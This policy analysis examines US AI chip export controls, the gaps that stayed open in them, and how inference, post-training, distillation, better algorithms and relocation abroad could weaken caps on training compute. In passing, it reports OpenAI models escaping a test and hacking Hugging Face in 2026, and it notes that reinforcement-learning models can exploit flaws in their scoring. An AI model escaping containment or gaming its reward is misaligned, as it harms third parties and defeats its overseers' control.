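The government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, then began allowing sales again that summer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further, letting exporters apply, case by case, to sell chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 in raw computation and has faster memory than the H20.

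The 2026 conditions are harder to design around than the earlier ones. They count memory speed, the feature Nvidia exploited with the H20. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a special version for China doesn't qualify. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. Sales to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, whereas the earlier rules didn't limit how many permitted chips a company could buy.

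A chip approved for export may still not find a buyer. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. The 2023 rule required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, to stop them from setting up their own data centres abroad. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this requirement was still in force, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern about such rentals in Southeast Asia.

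The bureau moved to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on the 19th. Its stated aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing above a total score of 12 million (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get one.

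The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Companies can also design around the 12 million limit, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours to train, so a company could repeat that run on 760 H100s in about five months without the data centre reaching the limit. The rule adds data centres together only if they are linked and share work. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If the earlier pattern repeats, rented capacity will cluster at unlinked sites, each just below the limit.

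### How long each gap stayed open

| Gap | Way round the rule | When the government acted | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data speed, from October 2022 | A800 and H800 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| Memory speed, from November 2023 | H20 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| Rented chips, from November 2023 | Foreign-owned data centres | November 2026 | 36 months |

These gaps are short by the standards of arms treaties, because one government can change its own rule without negotiating, but they are long for this industry. IFP calculates that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months, long enough for DeepSeek to acquire the chips it used for its best-known models. After the 2023 revision, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but Nvidia's H20 then stayed on sale for more than a year.

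Advance notice lengthens the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a request for longer notice periods because, it said, six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. In December 2024 the government restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and according to IFP, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. The restriction would therefore have started to affect Huawei about a year after it came into force.

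### What the controls cost Chinese developers

Chinese developers responded partly by getting more out of the chips they could buy. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing, such as compressing models and adapting them by retraining only a few parameters. They also counted how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

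This is decent evidence that Chinese developers changed direction, but weaker evidence that the chip rules caused the change. The Chinese government had been promoting open collaboration since 2015, and open models were improving quickly in the same years. Developers outside China also had reason to use less computing power. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, while American developers could buy any chip they wanted.

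DeepSeek's success, often cited as proof that the controls failed, mainly shows that their first version left a large gap, since the H800 was almost as good for training as the banned chip. Efficiency gains also don't make up for a shortage of chips if competitors can use the same gains. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company could apply them to a much larger number of better chips.

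DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but the chips' specifications support his claim. Matching the raw computing speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, plus extra electricity, wiring and space. Chinese chips were not a full replacement either. In 2025 IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had parts to make only about a million of these chips. Smugglers also brought some controlled chips into China, so export records understate what developers there have.

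Jin and colleagues note that the H20 licence requirement also left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, which helps to explain why it kept redesigning its chips.

The controls seem to have made training in China slower and more expensive without stopping it, and the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months. Chinese developers might have trailed anyway, so that lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls. A better test would compare Chinese companies that had large stocks of chips before October 2022 with similar companies that did not. If the controls mattered, the companies with fewer chips should have fallen further behind, and the gap should have narrowed while the H800 was on sale.

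## Limits on AI training runs: how far other sources of capability can replace training compute

A limit on training runs would cap the number of operations a developer may use to train one model, whatever chips it uses, whereas chip controls restrict the machines it can buy. No government has enforced such a limit, so nobody can compare capabilities before and after one. A forecast has to start from the other sources of capability and how much of each would be needed to make up for the missing training compute.

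### Thresholds in law and caps in proposals

The laws in force in December 2026 use reporting thresholds. A developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute has extra duties but may still train the model. A cap would forbid training above that amount, but so far caps exist only in proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Operations | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties for developers with enough revenue |
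| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks |
| MIRI proposal | 10²⁴ | Training forbidden |
| MIRI proposal | 10²³ | Post-training forbidden |
| MIRI proposal | 10²² | Training needs approval and oversight |

The European figure only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, and it must keep the criteria up to date (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

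The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes MIRI's three limits.

### Why a cap gives a stronger reason to substitute

A cap on training compute can give developers a much stronger reason to find substitutes than a reporting threshold does. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. If the tests and paperwork required above a reporting threshold cost $5 million, a developer saves at most $5 million by staying below it, and would cross it for a modest improvement in the model. Under a cap, the developer can't pay to go over, so substitutes are worth up to the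 full value of the capability it would otherwise lose, which could be billions of dollars.

No developer is publicly known to have sized a training run to stay below a threshold. The closest evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That figure includes post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

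This doesn't look like avoidance. Some of the models were far below 10²⁶ rather than just under it, and McCandlish credits better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has also asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models. But most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't check whether new models bunch just below a threshold, as they could spot the H20 from its chip specifications.

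Capable models can fall outside a law without anyone evading it. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aftermath. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not apply, and McCandlish attributes this to the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

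### More inference compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives better answers. Each extra token takes more inference compute, which does not count as training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this weakens training thresholds. Citing earlier research, Ord estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

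effective orders = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 10,000 times as much inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude, the exponent of its equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs almost like a model trained with 10²⁷. A regulator who counted only training compute would put it well below every threshold now in law. The multiplier is plausible, since OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord suggests that somebody might go to 100,000 times for a handful of important tasks.

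Counting inference compute as well would not easily fix this. A training threshold separates models that might be dangerous from those that are not. If it also included inference, the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

In the February 2025 version, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October he had softened the claim. Large models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. With many inference-scaling methods, more tokens stop helping after a certain point.

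Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in a fellowship project at MIRI in August 2026. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by each model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens it used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

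Ruiloba Portilla reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within the one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023. However, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that the rate varies a lot between techniques and subjects.

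The test therefore supports Ord's exchange rate. If one order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of training compute, then replacing one order of training compute takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of inference compute. But Ruiloba Portilla disputes how far the exchange can go. Among models released in each half-year, scores levelled off past some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. It is therefore doubtful that a 10²⁴ model could stand in for a 10²⁷ one. However, the number of tokens models could use before their scores levelled off generally grew over time, so the limit is rising, which favours Ord's position.

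How well extra inference can replace training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Ord expects inference to help most with long tasks and tasks whose answers can be checked, but these results, which come from only one pair of models, suggest that those may be the tasks where a small model benefits least from it.

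The data have other weaknesses:

- Most developers don't publish their training compute, and the errors in the estimates are large enough to change the exchange rate.
- There are few results for any one combination of training compute, tokens and release date, and most concern science and mathematics.
- A token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model, so tokens are a rough measure of inference compute.
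- The analysis covers single attempts at a question. It leaves out the method of generating many answers and keeping the best, which is another way to spend inference compute.

The result may also not hold under a lasting worldwide cap. These small models were developed when larger ones existed, and some probably learned from the larger models' outputs. Under such a cap, new small models would have no newer, larger models to learn from, so other sources of capability might replace less training compute.

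DeepSeek-R1, a frequently cited case, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 (Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*). That is below the EU's threshold but above MIRI's cap. However, OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, and o1 is also a reasoning model, so the match doesn't show how much training compute R1's longer reasoning replaced.

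### What the extra inference costs

Suppose a cap forces a developer to train with 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵. That saves 9 × 10²⁴ operations once, but each query then takes more operations for as long as people use the model.

By the 1.4 figure, the smaller model needs 25 times as many tokens for the same quality of answer. Each token takes fewer operations, though, because a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute when developers train as efficiently as possible. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is therefore √10, or about 3.2, times smaller and uses about 3.2 times fewer operations per token. Each query then takes 25/3.2, or about 8, times as many operations.

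If a query takes the larger model 10¹⁵ operations, enough for an answer of about 1,700 tokens, it takes the smaller one about 7.9 × 10¹⁵. The difference is 6.9 × 10¹⁵, so the training saving is used up after

(9 × 10²⁴) / (6.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 billion queries

The table repeats this for other exchange rates, including the factor of 14 from Ruiloba Portilla's own token counts.

| Tokens needed | Operations per query | Queries that use up the saving |
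|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 4.2 billion |
| 14 times | 4.4 times | 2.6 billion |
| 25 times | 7.9 times | 1.3 billion |
| 100 times | 32 times | 290 million |

Developers often make models smaller than the most efficient size for training and train them for longer, because small models are cheaper to run. If the two models were the same size, each token would cost the same to generate, and using 25 times as many tokens would cancel out the saving after only 375 million queries.

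A service that answers a billion queries a day would use up the saving on its second day. But someone who wants only a thousand very good answers needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ extra operations, or five hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Substitution therefore takes far less compute for a few valuable uses than for mass use. A cap would do more to slow the automation of ordinary office work than to stop someone who needs a few dozen good answers about making a weapon, if extra inference can supply those answers at all.

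Even with a much wider gap in training compute, the cost of extra inference would do little to prevent substitution. At the same exchange rate between training and inference, replacing a model trained with 10²⁷ operations with one trained with 10²⁴ would take about 16,000 times as many tokens and about 500 times as many operations per query. A thousand such queries would still cost only about $7,000. The main obstacle is that the gains from extra inference level off. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that training and inference can often replace each other over a range of a few orders of magnitude. A cap one order of magnitude below the frontier therefore probably loses much of its effect for these uses, while a cap three orders below may keep most of it.

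Inference is also hard to police. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it.

### More post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model on particular skills, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This later training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain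 came from o1's longer answers rather than the extra training.

Figures that developers recently released support the same point. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared pretraining loss with an index of overall capability, in figures that a Japanese news site reproduces (oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)).

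| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons do not separate the effects of post-training and longer reasoning, but together the two clearly replaced a large amount of pretraining.

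Post-training seems to yield smaller gains as developers do more of it. Ord reports that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations to post-train Grok 4 without a marked improvement, and has estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord read the estimate off a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and that newer training methods may do much better, but Epoch AI doesn't have good data either.

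How much post-training weakens a rule depends on which compute the rule counts. The revoked American order added pretraining and post-training together, and the EU counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under such rules, post-training helps a developer only while it yields more capability per operation than pretraining does. That advantage should shrink as post-training grows. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and post-training then uses as much of the developer's allowance as pretraining does.

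A harder problem is that a cap doesn't remove the models that already exist. Under the regime Barnett describes, which is built on MIRI's proposal, people could keep running them. A developer subject to a 10²⁴ cap could therefore start with a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, post-train it further and give it more time to reason. The 10²⁴ model in the worked example is only the best that a developer could build from scratch, and the best legally available system would be well ahead of it from the first day of the cap.

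MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training narrows this gap. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning alone. According to Epoch AI, this training took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, or roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. MIRI's limit would have forbidden it as a single run, although better methods may since have reduced the compute needed for the same gain.

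Shifting to post-training could also make models more dangerous. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) objected in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises the worry that developers would turn to reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model that trains on scores can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its developers wanted. The substitute could then do more harm per unit than what it replaced, as when heroin replaced OxyContin. Nobody has measured whether it would, and Pachocki's and Kaplan's companies both have a commercial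 interest in which measure the industry adopts.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that avoided the letter Z altogether would predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit, while remaining almost as capable. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

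### Learning from an existing model's outputs

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the teacher's compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for modern models, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ operations would have a nearly equal student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, below the thresholds in both California and the EU. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the student would probably match its teacher less closely in practice.

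Developers can also have one model write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its entire pretraining. The EU includes such compute in a model's total, while the American order did not. In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. Epoch AI finds that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, even though most of what the student learns comes from the teacher's training. Epoch AI wrote this analysis with policy staff at Google DeepMind, which such rules cover, but that company's interest in the rules doesn't change what the policies count.

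How much these methods weaken a rule depends on whether it is a threshold or a cap. With a reporting threshold, the teacher model has usually gone through the reporting process already, so the regulator knows roughly what a student model might be able to do, but not who has one. Under a worldwide cap, nobody can train a stronger teacher, so distillation makes existing capability cheaper and more common but does little to raise the highest level of capability. That spread matters a great deal if the danger is misuse of abilities that models already have, and much less if the danger comes from models more capable than any today.

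There may be a way to climb without a stronger teacher. Ord describes a loop that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go:

1. Give the current model much more inference. AlphaGo Zero searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it play far better than the model could on instinct.
2. Train the model to predict, without the search, the moves it chose with the search.
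3. Repeat with the improved model.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. By the end of training it played at professional level even without search. If this loop of searching and then training on the results worked as well for language models, a developer could turn inference into lasting capability, and a cap that counted only the final training step would miss most of the compute.

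Go has a winner, so the program can learn from every game which moves worked. Mathematics and programming are similar, because a computer can check a proof or run code. An essay or a business plan is much harder to score automatically, and errors in the scoring could build up from one round to the next. Ord says it is not at all clear whether the loop would work, or how soon it would level off.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this process are in place, but not that anyone is running it. Models are getting smaller relative to their training, which makes them cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. That figure depends heavily on the method. A weighted average gives a factor of 27 without the lowest score level and 32,000 with it, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability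 falls by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. Even the lowest estimate would make synthetic data much cheaper within a couple of years.

### Better algorithms and the erosion of any fixed limit

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It improves every year, so a limit that stays at the same number of operations permits more capable models over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The time it takes to offset a cut in training compute is

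years = log(size of the cut) / log(yearly improvement)

At 3-fold a year, developers make up for a tenfold cut in about 2.1 years. At 60-fold it takes less than seven months.

Most algorithmic progress under a cap would have happened without it, so it isn't displacement. If capped models catch up after two years with the frontier from before the cap, that doesn't show the cap failed, because the frontier would have advanced too without it.

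Delay is a better measure of what a cap achieves. Suppose a cap freezes training runs at today's largest size, and a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency). Without the cap, developers would make their runs 4 times larger each year, roughly the pace Epoch AI gives for pretraining.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Danger reached without the cap | Danger reached with the cap | Delay |
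|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |

The same cap causes eight times as much delay if algorithms improve at the slow rate rather than the fast one. This uncertainty affects the forecast more than anything known about inference.

Recent evidence makes the slow end of the range look less likely. If most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations and some of them advanced the frontier, much of the progress must have come from something other than larger runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a similar comment that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Larsen and colleagues also see a remarkable acceleration over the past year in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining seemed to be stalling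 when Ord wrote in 2025. That part of the case for shifting attention to inference is now out of date, but the tradeoff between training and inference still holds.

### Whether a cap would speed up algorithmic progress

A cap would change the rate of algorithmic progress as well as the starting point. If it pushed developers in the 3-fold case to improve algorithms 4-fold a year, they would reach the dangerous capability after 5.0 years instead of 6.3. That would remove 1.3 of the 3.5 years of delay, a displacement rate of 37% measured in time. If the cap instead slowed progress to 2-fold a year, there would be a diffusion of benefits, with the delay growing from 3.5 years to 7.2.

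A shortage of compute seems to encourage efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how developers with little compute try to get more out of it, and after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese research moved towards methods that use less. But a shortage also leaves fewer chips for experiments, whereas a cap on individual training runs leaves a developer with all of its chips. A company that could have used 10²⁷ operations to train one model could instead do a thousand trial runs of 10²⁴ each. That would allow much more research on methods that work below the cap, which is the main reason to expect a cap to speed progress at first.

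Other effects would slow algorithmic progress. Some methods show their advantage only in large runs, and nobody could test them under a cap. Part of the measured improvement probably comes from small models learning from larger ones, and this gain would fade as small models learned what they could from the existing larger ones. Investors might also put less money into research if they no longer expected much more capable models.

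AI systems that do research could outweigh all of this. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. A cap on training would allow that research to continue, since it mostly needs inference and small experiments. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which this research would use, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well.

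In its first year or two, a cap on run size alone seems more likely to speed up algorithmic progress than to slow it, but the evidence is indirect and the size of the effect is unknown. The effect would also be hard to measure. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year before a cap and 15-fold a year afterwards, the cap might have caused the difference, or AI researchers might have become better at their work.

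## Limits on AI training runs: relocation to other countries and developers

Extra inference, post-training and better algorithms would weaken a cap on training runs even if every country enforced it. If only some did, large training runs could also continue in the others. A capped developer might train its next model abroad, or investors might build their next data centres there. Customers and researchers might also move to developers that the cap doesn't cover.

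No country has capped AI training runs, so a forecast of relocation has to rely on where the chips and developers are now and how companies have responded to other rules.

### Where the chips and developers are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance), so China has roughly 1.7 million.

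*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of these machines remotely, so the chips' location doesn't determine who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, just over a third of the world total, based on adding up the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of the rest is used for other work, and a smaller developer with enough money could rent some of it.

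Few companies train models near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run to date. Some companies will train more than one of these models, so there will be fewer developers than models.

Chinese data centres are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But at the speed assumed in the previous section, this data centre alone could supply the 70 million H100-hours needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A run of 10²⁷ would take it about a year. China's shortage of chips therefore probably limits the number of experiments its developers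 can do and customers they can serve more than the size of a single run.

New chips are harder to get outside the American supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei has also postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). AI training is therefore much less mobile than coca growing, because a developer that loses access to American-designed chips has almost nowhere else to buy chips in quantity, while a coca buyer can find new growers in many countries.

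### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached each model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

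Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on the questions in a private benchmark, so the longer figure may be closer to the difference users would notice.

The lag in a particular dangerous skill can be longer than the general lag. The earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot released it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of K3's hacking skills in July 2026. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best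 closed models averaged about 20 such attacks. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

All of these comparisons use public models. American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, in which case the true lag is longer.

### What a short lag means for a unilateral cap

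A unilateral cap on the leader's training runs delays any capability that requires a run above the cap by about as long as the followers lag, provided they keep their pace. Suppose the United States forbids any run larger than today's largest, and Chinese developers, now three months behind, continue at their present pace. Such a capability, which American developers would have reached in 12 months, then appears in China after 15. If the lag were nine months, the delay would be nine months.

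Chinese developers might not keep up their earlier pace once American models stopped improving, because they would have less to learn from those models by distillation. If they matched the American models in three months and then advanced at half their earlier pace, they would take 3 + 24 = 27 months to reach the same capability, a delay of 15 months.

The evidence on how much Chinese developers depend on American models is thin. In October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely, according to press reports summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation, because it improved after American companies had strengthened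 their defences. But they did so in September and Moonshot launched the model in late October, so Moonshot could have collected what it needed beforehand.

A cap well below the present frontier would have a different effect, because some foreign models already exceed it. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took more than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the United States alone adopted that limit, American companies could legally download such models but not train equivalents.

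A unilateral cap by a country with no frontier developer might keep local companies from catching up, but it would hardly delay the most capable models, which would be developed elsewhere.

### Forecasts for different levels of coverage

We can use the supply-and-demand formula to get a rough displacement rate by treating work done by advanced models as the product. A cap makes covered developers' models less capable at a given price, which affects customers much as a price rise does. The table uses each group's share of computing capacity as its share of supply.

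It assumes a demand elasticity of −1. Demand is probably at least this responsive, because AI use has grown so much as prices have fallen rapidly. The supply elasticity is 1 if developers outside the limits struggle to get chips, and 5 if they expand as readily, relative to demand, as the foreign bank branches in Britain did. Europe's 5% share is a projection for 2031 from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and the 2% for holdouts in the last row is an assumption.

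| Who adopts the cap | Uncovered share | Rate with supply elasticity of 1 | Rate with supply elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe alone | 95% | 49% | 83% |
| United States alone | 28% | 22% | 58% |
| Everyone except China | 10% | 9% | 33% |
| Nearly everyone | 2% | 2% | 9% |

Covering more countries lowers the leakage rate a great deal, but the assumed supply elasticity matters about as much. After an American cap, uncovered developers might replace a fifth of the lost work or more than half, depending on the elasticity.

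The formula fits AI only loosely, partly because few firms compete. Ritz showed that rivals in such an industry can replace more of the lost output, so several figures in the table may be too low.

Training also has a large fixed cost, which does not depend on how many customers the finished model has. Displacement may therefore come in jumps, when a developer gains enough revenue to afford a larger run. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If a tenth of those two companies' AI revenue went to the Chinese firms, the Chinese firms' AI revenue would roughly double, and one of them might then be able to afford a run that it previously could not.

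A developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, but running the copies takes computing capacity. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines. Those machines can be in the country with the cap, because a cap on training leaves inference legal. Developers outside the cap can therefore supply a great deal of work at the level of their best existing model, but they have to train a better model to supply work above that level.

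The formula's biggest problem is that it adds up everyone's output, while a cap is meant to limit the most capable model anywhere. In the last row, holdouts have 2% of the world's capacity, or about 340,000 H100 equivalents, which is enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about three months. The displacement rate would be tiny, but one holdout with the necessary skills could defeat the purpose of the cap.

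Limits that covered nearly every country would still help, because participating countries could stop selling chips to those that refused to join. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to deal with a few such states. Some developers or governments might also train models in secret, which becomes harder to rule out as the number of untracked chips grows.

### Training abroad

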